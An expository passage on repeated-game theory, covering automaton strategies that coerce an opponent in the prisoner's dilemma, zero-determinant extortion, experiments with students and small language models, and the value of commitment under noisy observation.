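A machine invented for illustration plays the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs: 3 each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 4 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. While the opponent cooperates, the machine alternates between defecting (D) and cooperating (C). If the opponent defects, the machine plays D for three rounds, whatever the opponent does, and then starts again.

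| State | Machine plays | Next state if opponent plays C | Next state if opponent plays D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | D | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | C | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | D | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | D | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | D | 1 | 1 |

The machine is connected and contains exactly three loops. In states 3, 4 and 5, the opponent's action doesn't affect what happens next, so the opponent should play D for 1 point rather than C for 0.

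| Loop | Opponent's payoffs | Opponent's average | Machine's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 (always cooperate) | 0, 3 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (defect only when the machine cooperates) | 0, 4, 1, 1, 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 (always defect) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any infinite sequence of play against this machine can be broken into these three loops, so no strategy, however complex, averages more than 1.5 per round. The opponent does best by cooperating in every round, even when the machine defects. The machine's payoff then alternates between 4 and 3.

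The length of the punishment and the machine's first move after it both matter. With only two rounds of punishment, the opponent would get 6 points every four rounds from the middle loop. That average of 1.5 is the same as for obeying, so the opponent would have no reason to prefer obeying. Three rounds would also fail if the machine played C instead of D right after them, because the opponent could then defect at once and repeatedly collect 4, 1, 1 and 1, an average of 1.75.

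A larger machine can demand slightly more. If it plays C in a share p of the rounds, an obedient opponent averages 3p and the machine averages 4 − p. The opponent has to get more than the 1 it could have by always defecting, so p must be above ⅓ and the machine's average must stay below 3⅔. As p comes closer to ⅓, the punishment has to become longer. (The machine only makes one loop more attractive than the others. Some strategies in this game go further and fix a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs.)

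Unlike with grim, occasional mistakes don't ruin the arrangement. If the machine misreads one action in a hundred, it will sometimes punish an obedient opponent for three rounds by mistake and then return to state 1. The machine's average drops from 3.5 to about 3.43, and the opponent's from 1.5 to about 1.48. An opponent that defects whenever the machine cooperates still averages only about 1.40.

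The opponent doesn't need much memory to obey, either. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) treats a player with bounded memory as one whose next action depends only on the last few rounds. The opponent of such a player therefore faces a planning problem with finitely many situations, and such problems always have a best plan that depends only on the current situation. An opponent who remembers the same few rounds can therefore carry out a best reply. Similarly, a best reply to an n-state machine never needs more than n states. Against the five-state machine, the opponent needs only one state because it cooperates every time, though unlimited ability helps it find this reply.

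The opponent does have to look further ahead than the current round. An opponent that predicts the machine's next action perfectly and maximises its payoff for that round will always play D, because D gives a higher payoff against either action. Both players then get 1. Kang makes the same distinction between AI agents that predict only the next action and agents that guess the other side's whole strategy and plan against it. In Kang's theory, the short-sighted agents settle on an equilibrium of the one-round game, while the planners can sustain equilibria that depend on future rewards. Simulations with the language model Qwen 3.5-27B fit this prediction in five repeated games. However, the model played against copies of itself, so the simulations don't show whether it would learn to obey a fixed machine that takes most of the gains. The theory also assumes that the planner's prior beliefs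 don't rule out the way the game is actually played. A planner that had never considered a machine like the one above might not discover that cooperating would raise its payoff.

### When the opponent has to discover the threat

Gilboa and Samet exclude machines such as grim, which Fortnow and Whang call vengeful because they may punish a player forever for something it did early in the game. If these machines are allowed, the opponent no longer has a dominant strategy. Suppose the opponent faces either grim or a contrary machine, which plays C forever if the opponent's first action was D and otherwise plays D forever. The opponent should begin with C and keep cooperating against grim, for an average of 3, but begin with D and keep defecting against the contrary machine, for an average of 4. If it begins with the wrong action, it gets at most 1 per round for the rest of the game. No first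 move is right against both machines, and the opponent can't find out which one it faces without making that move.

Fortnow and Whang therefore weaken the definition of dominance by allowing a grace period. A strategy is "eventually dominant" if, against each possible machine, there is some round after which it does as well as any other strategy that made the same moves up to that round. They prove that a computable, eventually dominant strategy exists against all finite automata, connected or not. The opponent first tries to move the machine into a group of states that the machine can never leave. Inside that group every state can be reached from every other, so Gilboa and Samet's method applies.

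Under this theorem, a weaker player that uses grim does badly. The only group of states that grim can never leave is its punishment state. An opponent who follows Fortnow and Whang's method will defect, get stuck there with an average payoff of 1, and still count as eventually optimal, since nothing it could do from then on would raise its payoff. The weaker player also gets 1. So an unforgiving machine is a good threat only if the opponent knows about it beforehand. If the opponent has to learn by experiment, the weaker player should choose a forgiving machine, like the one with five states.

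Forgiveness doesn't guarantee that the opponent will learn quickly. Fortnow and Whang describe a connected machine that plays D until the opponent plays a secret sequence of actions, or password. After that it plays C for as long as the opponent plays D, which gives the opponent 4 points per round. If the opponent ever plays C, the machine goes back to waiting for the password. A password of 20 actions takes 21 states. Whatever search method the opponent uses, it will miss some password of this length in the first 2²⁰ rounds (about a million), and it gets at most 1 point per round until it finds the password. Ten more states raise the number of rounds to about a billion.

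No weaker player would want to use this machine, because it ends up with 0 per round. But a machine that hid something more profitable for itself behind the password, such as the alternation of D and C, would face the same delay, and its owner would probably wait a very long time for the first 3.5. Possible passwords also cause trouble for a weaker player that has hidden nothing. An opponent already earning 1.5 by obeying can't rule out that a stranger sequence would earn it 4, and if it is patient enough, it will keep interrupting its obedience to check. If the weaker player has some way to show the opponent its machine, it can avoid both problems.

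Matching pennies has no counterpart to the password machine. The opponent can win any round by predicting the machine's action, whatever that action is, so the machine cannot reward or punish it for earlier moves. This is why Fortnow and Whang's fast learning method works in matching pennies but not in the prisoner's dilemma. A weaker player can therefore make its machine slow for the opponent to learn only in games where the weaker player has some influence over the opponent's best possible payoff.

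A weaker player with a real computer could use any strategy that runs in polynomial time, not just those a finite automaton can carry out. Fortnow and Whang's results suggest that this extra power can make its threats less effective. One of their strategies gives the opponent a reward when it stops waiting. The reward grows the longer the opponent waits, but an opponent that waits forever gets nothing. Stopping a little later is always better, so even an opponent with unlimited computing power has no best reply.

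Another of their strategies for the prisoner's dilemma has a best reply that no computer can carry out. The strategy plays in phases, each twice as long as the one before. In each phase it tests one combination of a computer program, an earlier round and a running time in steps. If the program, given the history up to that round, would have taken exactly that many steps to choose the action the opponent then took, the strategy plays D for the entire phase, and otherwise it plays C. The phases eventually cover every combination.

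Any opponent that runs a program is therefore caught repeatedly, and each punishment phase lasts about as long as all the earlier phases combined. Even if the opponent had been getting 4 in every round until then, its average falls to (4 + 1)/2, or 2.5. There is a strategy that is never caught and averages 4, but following it requires knowing, for every program, whether that program would eventually have answered D. No computer can work this out in general, so an opponent limited to computable strategies can't get close to the payoff of its best reply.

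Neither strategy helps a blackmailer. Blackmail requires the weaker player to know the opponent's best reply, and the opponent to be able to find it. A finite automaton always meets the first condition, because one of its finitely many loops must be the best, and a small automaton usually meets the second. If the states can act at random, there may be no exact best reply. Fortnow and Whang give an example in matching pennies of a small random machine against which the opponent can average 1 − 2⁻ᵏ for any k, but never exactly 1. This hardly matters in practice, since k = 20 already brings the opponent within a millionth of 1. The strategy that checks programs is a far greater obstacle to blackmail, because it keeps every computable opponent at least 1.5 points per round below the best possible average.

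### Patience, second thoughts and an opponent that commits

Long-run averages assume that the opponent is infinitely patient. Suppose it values each round at 0.9 times the one before, or equivalently that the game has a 10% chance of ending after every round. The opponent is most tempted to defect when the five-state machine is about to play C. Obeying from then on is worth 15.79 to the opponent, while defecting once and then obeying is worth 15.76. At 0.89, defecting is worth slightly more, 14.44 compared with 14.43 for obeying. So the machine works only in games that are expected to last about ten more rounds or longer. Punishing forever would deter an opponent that values each round at as little as about 0.77 times the one before, but then the machine would no longer be connected.

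A known final round only slightly weakens the machine's control, provided the opponent knows the machine from the beginning. The usual argument that two fully rational players won't cooperate in such a game works backward from the end. Both will defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. The five-state machine doesn't reason this way, and its opponent knows that. In a game of 100 rounds, the opponent's best reply is to cooperate 99 times and defect in the last round, when the machine plays C for the fiftieth time. The machine then averages 3.47 per round and the opponent 1.51. If the opponent first needs a few dozen rounds of experiments to learn how the machine works, much of the game is over before it starts cooperating consistently.

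The owner may also be tempted to cut the punishment short, so it is better off if it can't reprogram the machine during the game. If the opponent defects, the owner gets 1 point in each of the three punishment rounds, but would get 3.5 per round by going straight back to the old arrangement. Completing the punishment therefore leaves it 7.5 points worse off. An opponent that expects the owner to give up after one round can repeat a cycle of 0, 4 and 1 points, which averages 1.67 per round and beats obeying.

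The opposite temptation arises while the opponent obeys, because the machine then never enters states 3, 4 and 5. An owner whose utility falls with each added state, as in Rubinstein's model, would like to remove them. That would leave a two-state machine that alternates D and C regardless of what the opponent does. The opponent's best reply is to defect every time, which gives it 2.5 and leaves the machine with 0.5, less than the machine could get by always playing D.

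Finally, the blackmail works only on an opponent that takes the machine as given and replies to it. An opponent that refuses and defects forever loses only 0.5 per round, while the weaker player loses 2.5, so a reputation for refusing might be worth the loss. The opponent might also have committed to a machine of its own, such as the six-state rule from earlier, which switches to D forever once the other side defects. The five-state machine opens with D, so the six-state rule would start its punishment immediately and both players would get 1 in every round. If the weaker player knew about the rule and could still change its plans, its best reply would be to give up its machine and always cooperate, for an average of 1.2.

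## Strategies that fix the relation between the two payoffs

The five-state machine made obedience the opponent's best reply, but an opponent that disobeyed could still produce many other pairs of payoffs. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that a player who remembers only the last round can control the result more tightly, as long as it can randomise. On a graph with one player's long-run payoff on each axis, this player can choose a straight line, and the two payoffs will fall on it whatever the opponent does. Strategies that do this are called zero-determinant strategies because the original proof required certain determinants to equal zero (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013, *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*).

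Most research on these strategies uses a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 instead of 4. The other payoffs are the same as before.

### Why the payoffs stay on a line

A zero-determinant strategy for this game consists of a first move and four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round. Let CD stand for a round in which the weaker player cooperated and the opponent defected, and let p(CD) be the probability that the weaker player cooperates in the round after it. The same notation applies to the other three outcomes, CC, DC and DD.

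The proof uses the fact that nobody can start cooperating much more often than they stop. Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, gives a short derivation, which goes roughly like this:

1. After CC, the weaker player has just cooperated and will cooperate again with probability p(CC). Its tendency to cooperate has therefore changed by p(CC) − 1. After CD the change is p(CD) − 1, after DC it is p(DC), and after DD it is p(DD).
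2. Add up the expected changes over the whole game. Everything in between cancels, which leaves the probability of cooperating at the end minus the probability at the start. That difference always lies between −1 and 1.
3. In a long game, the average change per round is therefore practically zero.
4. The weaker player picks its four probabilities so that the change after each outcome equals α × (its own payoff) + β × (the opponent's payoff) + γ, where α, β and γ are numbers of its choice. The changes average zero, so this sum does too. The long-run payoffs then satisfy α × (own average) + β × (opponent's average) + γ = 0.

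Some lines are out of reach, because the four numbers have to be probabilities between 0 and 1.

A better memory doesn't help the opponent escape. Even if it bases each move on the last million rounds, it only affects how often each of the four outcomes occurs, and the changes average zero for any frequencies it can bring about. Press and Dyson showed this for opponents who also react only to the last round. Akin later extended the result to any opponent, assuming that the frequencies of the outcomes settle in the long run.

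Ueda shows that even this assumption is unnecessary. Suppose a tit-for-tat player, who copies the opponent's last action, faces an opponent that cooperates and defects in alternating blocks, each about three times as long as the one before. The average payoffs never settle, but the players' expected total payoffs never differ by more than 5 points. In general, the total deviation from the line stays below a fixed bound however long the game lasts, which is a stronger result than one about averages.

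A longer memory doesn't give the weaker player any more control either. Dimou and McAvoy (2025) prove in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* that, when later rounds count for less than earlier ones, if a strategy of any complexity can enforce a relation between the payoffs, so can one that uses only the opponent's last action and the probability with which the player itself last randomised. A linear program can check whether a relation is enforceable and construct the strategy in polynomial time. So a player with little memory and an ordinary computer can enforce any relation that a more capable player could enforce in the same position.

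### Extortion with a factor of three

Suppose the weaker player wants a surplus three times its opponent's, where a player's surplus is its average payoff minus the 1 point from mutual defection. The relation is then (own average − 1) = 3 × (opponent's average − 1). The next table gives the corresponding probabilities.

| Last round | Payoffs (weaker player first) | (own − 1) − 3 × (opponent's − 1) | Divided by 26 | Probability of C next |
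|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 3, 3 | −4 | −2/13 | 11/13 |
| CD | 0, 5 | −13 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| DC | 5, 0 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| DD | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds 1 to the column before it in the rows where the weaker player has just cooperated. Any divisor of 13 or more gives valid probabilities and the same line. Dividing by 13 gives probabilities of 9/13, 0, 7/13 and 0. It also halves the bound on the totals' distance from the line, from 26 points to 13, which matters in short games.

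These numbers produce a strategy that resembles an inconsistent tit-for-tat. The player usually returns cooperation, sometimes forgives a defection, and never cooperates after both have defected. If the opponent always cooperates, the weaker player ends up cooperating in 7 rounds out of 11 and defecting in the other 4. It averages 41/11, or about 3.73, and the opponent averages 21/11, or about 1.91. An opponent that tosses a fair coin every round gets 1.52 and gives the weaker player 2.56. If the opponent always defects, both get 1. Each pair of payoffs satisfies the relation, and the pair from constant cooperation is the highest the relation allows in this game, so the opponent's best reply is to cooperate every time.

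Other choices of α, β and γ give quite different strategies. An equaliser fixes the opponent's payoff and leaves the player's own payoff open. A generous strategy measures from the 3 points of mutual cooperation instead of the 1 point of mutual defection, and takes the larger share of any shortfall. Here are three strategies side by side, with the weaker player's payoff first in the last two columns:

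| Strategy | Probabilities of C after CC, CD, DC, DD | Relation enforced | If the opponent always cooperates | If the opponent always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionate | 11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0 | own − 1 = 3 × (opponent's − 1) | 3.73, 1.91 | 1, 1 |
| Equaliser | 2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3 | opponent's = 2 | 3.67, 2 | 0.75, 2 |
| Generous | 1, 2/11, 1, 4/11 | 3 − own = 3 × (3 − opponent's) | 3, 3 | 0.69, 2.23 |

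Over 1,000 rounds, the equaliser keeps the opponent's expected total between 1,997 and 2,003 points, however the opponent plays. A player can set the opponent's payoff this way at any level from 1 to 3, but it can't set its own. This is risky, because an opponent that gets 2 per round regardless can push the weaker player down to 0.75 without losing any points itself. The generous player can fall to 0.69, though the opponent gives up 0.77 points per round to do this. Of the three strategies, only the extortioner keeps the guaranteed 1 point per round.

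### Which point on the line

The line is guaranteed against every opponent, but the opponent chooses where on it the players end up. For an extortioner, the two ends differ by 2.73 points per round. To reach the upper end, the player has to rely on enforcement by incentive.

Press and Dyson had in mind an opponent that adjusts its behaviour to raise its own payoff, without thinking about why the other player acts as it does. Such an opponent moves up the line, giving the extortioner three extra points for each one it earns, and stops only when it is cooperating all the time. It doesn't need to be clever or to know that it faces a zero-determinant strategy.

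An opponent that does understand the strategy can refuse, as it could with the five-state machine, and defect until the extortioner offers better terms. The game then resembles an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Refusing lowers the opponent's payoff by 0.91 points per round and the extortioner's by 2.73. If the extortioner gives in and switches to the generous strategy, the opponent's payoff rises from 1.91 to 3. The opponent would lose about 9 points over ten rounds of refusal and gain back more than that in nine rounds of mutual cooperation. If the extortioner never gives in, the opponent never recovers its losses.

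Intelligence can therefore hurt or help the opponent, depending on whether the extortioner can change its strategy. The stronger player can also adopt a zero-determinant strategy. If both players extort, each enforces a line, and the lines cross only where both players get 1. If the opponent plays tit-for-tat, which enforces equal payoffs, the extortioner also gets 1.

### What people did when a program extorted them

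In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against a computer program. The students didn't know how long the game would last, or that their opponent was a program. The program played each student with one of four zero-determinant strategies: strong extortion (a factor of 3), mild extortion (a factor of 1.5), or the generous counterpart of either. With each point worth 10 cents, the strong extortioner would have earned about 37 cents per round against a student who always cooperated.

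The strong extortioner earned 19.2 cents, the mild extortioner 20.8, and the two generous programs 23.5 and 23.7. The extortioners beat their human opponents, but the generous programs earned on average over 18% more than the extortioners. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortioners and 67.7% against the generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one in thirty of those facing a generous program.

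The payoffs stayed close to the theoretical line, even in such a short game. The students who faced strong extortion took home €17.65 on average. Excluding the €10 they received for showing up, they earned about 12.8 cents per round, and the theoretical line gives 13.1. When a student cooperated 10% less against the strong extortioner, the student lost 1.1 cents per round and the program lost 2.9, a ratio of about 2.6, which is close to the theoretical value of 3.

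Hilbe and colleagues suggest that the students may have turned down money because 60 rounds were too few to work out a randomising opponent. However, students learned to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complicated and offered similar rewards for cooperating, and this counts against that explanation. Cooperation with generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten, while cooperation with extortionate programs rose only from 30.3% to 39.7%, which could be chance. More than half of the students said afterwards that concerns about equality had affected their decisions. They also tended to repay their opponent's last action, cooperating 81.1% of the time after it cooperated and 22.0% of the time otherwise. This habit alone would hold down cooperation with a program that defects often.

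Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, got the opposite result under different conditions. They ran the strong extortion and strong generosity programs against 256 students at Zhejiang University, divided into eight groups of 32. Half the students played at least 500 rounds and half at least 60. Within each half, 50% of the students knew that they were playing a fixed computer program, while the rest knew only that they had a fixed opponent.

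Extortion earned more than generosity only when students played the long game (500 rounds) and knew that they faced a program. In that case, extortion averaged 2.94 points per round and generosity averaged 2.26. Students cooperated at about the same rate with both (68% and 65%), and their cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred. When informed students played the short game, the two programs earned about the same. When students didn't know that they faced a program, generosity earned more in both the short and long games, and cooperation with the extortioner fell during the long game.

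Time to learn therefore doesn't explain everything, because students who had 500 rounds but no information became less willing to cooperate. The information could have worked because people care less about fairness when they play a machine, or because it makes little sense to bargain with a program that can't change its terms. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would treat a human with a fixed strategy the same way.

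Even in the best case, the extortioner averaged slightly less over the full 500 rounds than the 3 points per round that mutual cooperation gives. Its average rose above 3 only late in the game, reaching 3.13 over the last 60 rounds. A weaker player that can get stable mutual cooperation some other way has little reason to try extortion, unless the game is very long.

### When the extortioner is human too

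Unlike a program, a person can lose the nerve to stick with a strategy. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), Becks and Milinski had 102 students play 49 rounds of the same game in 51 pairs. Fifteen pairs had no extra incentive. In 18 pairs, one randomly chosen student would get a €10 bonus for finishing at least 10% ahead of the other. In the other 18, either student could win the bonus. For comparison, 49 rounds of mutual cooperation paid €14.70.

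Without the bonus, students cooperated in 55% of rounds and earned 23.1 cents per round. With it, they cooperated in 35% and earned about 19 cents. In the pairs where only one student could win the bonus, 10 of the 18 eligible students won it. Partners often punished the leading players by defecting, but the leading players did not become more cooperative. Where only one student could win the bonus, the leading players became less likely to return cooperation toward the end. Leading players earned less from the game itself than generous players in the pairs with no bonus, and came out ahead only once the bonus was added.

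The bonus gave these players a reason to hold out, and refusing is a poor tactic against anyone with such a reason. However, Becks and Milinski picked out the "extortioners" afterwards, partly by choosing players who had finished at least 10% ahead. They also acknowledge that the behaviour wasn't extortion in Press and Dyson's strict sense.

Other experiments also suggest that extortion by people depends on what the victim can do about it. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016) reports on groups in which one player had more power than the others. Powerful players who extorted earned 27.1 cents and the people they played against earned 16.1, while both sides earned 22.1 when the powerful player didn't extort. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) reports that people try to extort, but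 succeed only in games where extortion is part of some Nash equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts just destroyed cooperation.

### Firms and language models as opponents

Learning algorithms seem closer than students to the adaptive opponent that Press and Dyson imagined. Ueda, Yagi and Ichinose (2025), in *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game*, study firms that choose how much to produce, with a price that falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms earn 16 each when both produce the equilibrium amount. They could earn 18 each by both producing less, but each could then gain by producing more. Ueda, Yagi and Ichinose prove that one firm can force its long-run profit to equal the average profit of its competitors. In their simulations, a single learning competitor facing this strategy came to collude, as the theory predicts, because it could raise its own profit only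 by raising both firms' profits.

With two learning competitors, the same strategy didn't produce collusion, probably because it ties the firm's profit only to the other two firms' average profit, so each learner can still gain at the other's expense. This game also has no equaliser that switches between two output levels. A competitor can always earn exactly zero by producing nothing, so nobody can force its profit to be positive. It can also always lose money by flooding the market, so nobody can hold its profit at zero.

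Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested small open language models, with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters, against the four programs from the Kiel and Hamburg experiment, playing 50 games of 30 rounds against each. Models trained mainly to follow instructions were often reluctant to retaliate, which Jung and colleagues call "passive compliance" and regard as a weakness. Models trained to reason at length gave too much weight to the immediate payoff and undermined cooperation. Several of these became more willing to return cooperation after a brief reminder to maximise their total over all rounds.

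Compliance isn't always a mistake, though, because always cooperating is the best reply to a fixed extortioner. A compliant model may therefore be earning as much as it can. Compliance is a weakness against an opponent that would offer better terms if the model refused, but a program with fixed probabilities never changes its terms. A short-sighted reasoning model would be harder for a weaker player to extort, since it turns down a deal that would benefit both.

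### Short games, misread moves and opponents who leave

The line on the graph describes long-run averages. If later rounds count for less, the opening moves affect the payoffs and the player has to adjust. Suppose again that each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The extortioner should open with D and divide each of its four probabilities by 0.9, which gives about 0.94, 0.56, 0.30 and 0. The discounted payoffs then lie exactly on the old line. This works unless one of the probabilities would have to exceed 1. The version with 11/13 therefore fails when the discount factor falls below 11/13, or about 0.85. The version with 9/13 works down to a discount factor of 9/13, or about 0.69, and below that no strategy can enforce an extortion factor of 3.

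Milder extortion needs a higher discount factor. Enforcing an extortion factor of χ requires a discount factor of at least (2χ + 3)/(4χ + 1), or 0.78 for a factor of 2 and 0.86 for a factor of 1.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the smallest extortion factor that the player can enforce is about 1.3. Equal payoffs correspond to an extortion factor of 1 and would need a discount factor of 1. Dimou and McAvoy prove that tit-for-tat can enforce equal payoffs only in a game with no discounting. An opponent that defects first against tit-for-tat gains a 5-point lead, which affects the expected payoffs if the game might end soon.

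With observation errors, an extortioner can no longer be sure of earning at least as much as its opponent. It must never cooperate after mutual defection, but if it misreads the opponent's defection as cooperation, it will think that only it defected and will sometimes cooperate in the next round. With errors in 1% of rounds, an opponent that always defects averages 1.02 and the extortioner 0.995. This loss is tiny, and the payoffs hardly change against an opponent that always cooperates.

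A player who knows its error rate can recalculate the four probabilities to restore an exact line, but it has fewer lines to choose from. With perfect observation, a line with a factor of 3 can pass through any point of equal payoffs from 1 each (extortion) to 3 each (generosity). If the player remembers only the last round and misreads 1% of the opponent's moves, the range narrows to 1.04–2.95. At 10% it is 1.44–2.44, and once errors exceed one round in six, no line with this factor is possible. Errors therefore rule out pure extortion and pure generosity before more moderate relations.

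The weaker player also has to know what each outcome is worth to its opponent. *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency* (Liu, Wang and Wu, 2026) models players who lose some payoff when they act against their own inclination, by an amount the other side can't see. No strategy can then enforce an exact linear relation between the two payoffs. Under some conditions, a player can still enforce an inequality, such as keeping the opponent's payoff below a chosen level.

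Finally, the opponent may be able to leave. An extortioner that falls 5 points behind when the opponent defects needs later rounds to make up the loss, and it can't do so if the opponent quits right after defecting. Kangas (2026), in *Strategic Exit and Unilateral Control*, proves that if the opponent can quit after any round, a relation holds against every opponent only if it balances within each round. In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this rules out every relation between the two total payoffs alone. The remaining relations also involve the expected length of the game, and to enforce one, the player has to cooperate with the same probability in every round, whatever has happened so far. For example, a player who always cooperates makes twice its own total plus three times the opponent's total equal 15 times the expected number of rounds, but enforcing this relation has no obvious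 benefit for anyone.

Kangas describes what holds against every possible opponent, including those that leave even when leaving lowers their own payoff. An opponent that gets 1.91 per round from an extortioner and nothing after leaving still does best to stay and cooperate. It would leave if it could get 3 per round with another partner.

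## Whether the opponent can see a commitment and must believe it

In the Zhejiang experiment, extortion earned more than generosity only when the students knew that they faced a fixed program. The economist Thomas Schelling had argued more generally in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a player can gain by giving up options, because the other side then has to adapt to what is left. In one of his examples, a buyer wants a house worth $20,000 to him. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, forfeiting $5,000 if he does. A price of $17,000 would cost him $22,000 in total, so he would rather walk away. The seller can accept $16,000 or look for another buyer.

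Commitment appeals to a weaker player because the buyer doesn't have to bargain better than the seller. But Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, note that Schelling required the commitment to be irreversible and the other side to reliably learn of it. A seller who never hears about the bet may hold out for $19,000, and then there is no sale.

### What a visible commitment is worth

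Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asks whether the leader keeps the advantage when the other side sees the move imperfectly. His example starts from the game below. The payoffs, with the leader's listed first, are those in Turocy (2016), *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, but the action names are new.

| | Follower yields | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays Tough** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
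| **Leader plays Mild** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader plays Mild, which gives it 1 point more whatever the follower does. The follower therefore resists, and both get 4. If the leader can bind itself to Tough and the follower sees this, the follower yields, because yielding gets it 2 and resisting gets it 1, and the leader gets 5. The follower yields as long as it expects Tough more than half the time, so the leader can do better still by visibly committing to randomise, with Tough slightly more likely than Mild, which gets it almost 5.5 on average.

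How much a commitment is worth depends on the game. In chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. They get 3 each if both swerve and 0 each if they crash, and if only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. Here is what one player can get in four games:

| Game | No commitment (equilibrium payoffs) | Visible commitment to one action | Visible commitment to a mix |
|---|---|---|---|
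| Matching pennies | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, played once | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bagwell's game | 4 | 5 | almost 5.5 |
| Chicken | 1, 2 or 4 | 4 | 4 |

A leader that must pick a single action can lose by going first, as in matching pennies. If it can randomise, it never does worse than in equilibrium, as von Stengel and Zamir (2004) prove in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*. The result also covers correlated equilibria, in which a trusted device gives each player a private recommendation.

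The follower has to see the probabilities the leader commits to, though, and a single action reveals very little about them. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, gives the usual justification for assuming that the follower can see them: an attacker may watch a defender's actions many times before attacking, and so learn how often the defender takes each one. If the attacker can't watch, Conitzer considers an ordinary equilibrium the more natural prediction. A leader that can only restrict itself to certain sets of actions may end up with less than its worst payoff without commitment, according to Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier in *The Limits of Commitment*.

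### One wrong signal in a hundred

Now suppose that the leader chooses Tough or Mild, and the follower sees a signal of that choice that is right 99% of the time. Bagwell found that even this 1% error rate makes the leader lose all of its advantage, at least if neither player randomises.

Suppose the follower is certain that the leader has played Tough. If the follower then receives the signal "mild", they conclude that it is wrong and yield anyway. But then the leader can play Mild and get 6, so the follower had no grounds for certainty. Even if the signal is wrong only one time in a million, the only equilibrium without randomising is the one in which the leader plays Mild, the follower ignores the signal, and both get 4.

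In their reply, van Damme and Hurkens (1997), *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, show that everything depends on excluding randomisation. With it, Bagwell's game has another equilibrium, which is close to the leader outcome when the noise is small:

1. The leader plays Tough 99% of the time and Mild 1% of the time.
2. A follower who sees "tough" yields.
3. A follower who sees "mild" can't tell what happened. A rare Mild with a correct signal and a common Tough with a false one are equally likely (0.01 × 0.99 in both cases). The follower resists about 51% of the time.
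4. Playing Mild therefore gains the leader 1 point, but raises the chance of resistance by one half. Resistance costs 2 points, so the leader gains nothing by switching.

The leader averages about 4.99. If the signal were right 90% of the time, the leader would average 4.88, and at 75% the average would be 4.5. Turocy's calculations show that this equilibrium disappears below 75%, which leaves the leader with 4.

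In a third equilibrium, the leader plays Tough 1% of the time and averages 4.01. Van Damme and Hurkens offer a theory of equilibrium selection that favours the high payoff, but a proof that a good equilibrium exists is the weakest grade of enforcement. Huck and Müller tested how people behave by having 120 economics students in Berlin play a game with the same structure for five rounds, with a new partner each time. Participants drew numbered chips from an urn to determine whether a signal would be false. With 1% noise, the number of leaders choosing Tough rose from 13 out of 20 in the first round to 19 in the last. With 10% noise, it rose from 7 to 14. In Bagwell's equilibrium, no leader would choose Tough at either noise level.

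Charging the follower to observe the leader's action can remove the value of commitment, just as noise can. In *The Fragility of Commitment*, a follower who must pay even a small amount to look leaves the leader with no more than if nobody could observe the action. A follower who already expects Tough yields without paying to look, and the leader then switches to Mild. The value of commitment returns if the players are boundedly rational, for example if they always have some chance of making a mistake, but a smaller chance when the mistake would lose them more. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) also recovers the value of commitment for fully rational players who can buy a more or less precise signal, again by allowing randomisation.

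Bagwell's reading suits an opponent who has worked out beforehand what the leader will do and is sure enough to dismiss any contrary evidence. A secret, one-time decision encourages this reasoning. Van Damme and Hurkens's reading suits an opponent who has doubts, such as one who has met many similar leaders and knows that a few were bluffing.

A weaker player may have an unexpected advantage here because it makes mistakes. Suppose the leader always intends to play Tough but plays Mild by mistake 5% of the time, while the signal is wrong 1% of the time. A "mild" signal is then correct about 84% of the time, so the follower does best to believe it and resist. This gives the leader a good reason to intend Tough, and the leader averages about 4.93 without deliberately randomising. Noise also stops mattering if the leader cannot play Mild and the follower knows this for certain, because the follower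 then has nothing to infer from the signal.

### Commitment inferred from past behaviour

A player that can't bind itself may still convince others that it is bound if it acts as though it were. Suppose the leader in Bagwell's game faces many opponents in turn. Each plays only once but sees perfectly what the leader did in every earlier round. The opponents think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the leader is a type that always plays Tough.

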